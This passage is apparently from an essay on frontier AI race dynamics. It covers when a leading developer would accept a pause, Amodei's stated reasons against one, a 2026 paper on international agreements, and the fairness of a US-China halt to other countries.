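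A leader's willingness to give up its advantage depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In the example, the leader accepts an even chance of winning only if it puts the risk of extinction in a race above about 28%. If it considered a world led by its rival as bad as extinction, the figure would rise to about 44%. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he worries about authoritarian states and partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Better evidence of danger might therefore do more to persuade a leader like Anthropic to pause than a more even-handed treaty would.

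*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments willing to negotiate would probably both believe in the danger, because leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Those signatures are weak evidence of what either government would give up. The paper also notes that each country's incentives may change with small shifts in the gap between the leader and the runner-up, so a deal that both would sign now might be unacceptable to one of them a few months later.

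Mutual benefit works as a test only for parties that can refuse a halt. A government can impose one on a laboratory that would rather race, but legislators still have to decide how to share the burden fairly. The United States and China could agree on a halt that suited them both and left other countries permanently behind. Those countries would also be safer from extinction, but they would have had no chance to decide whether the terms were worth it.
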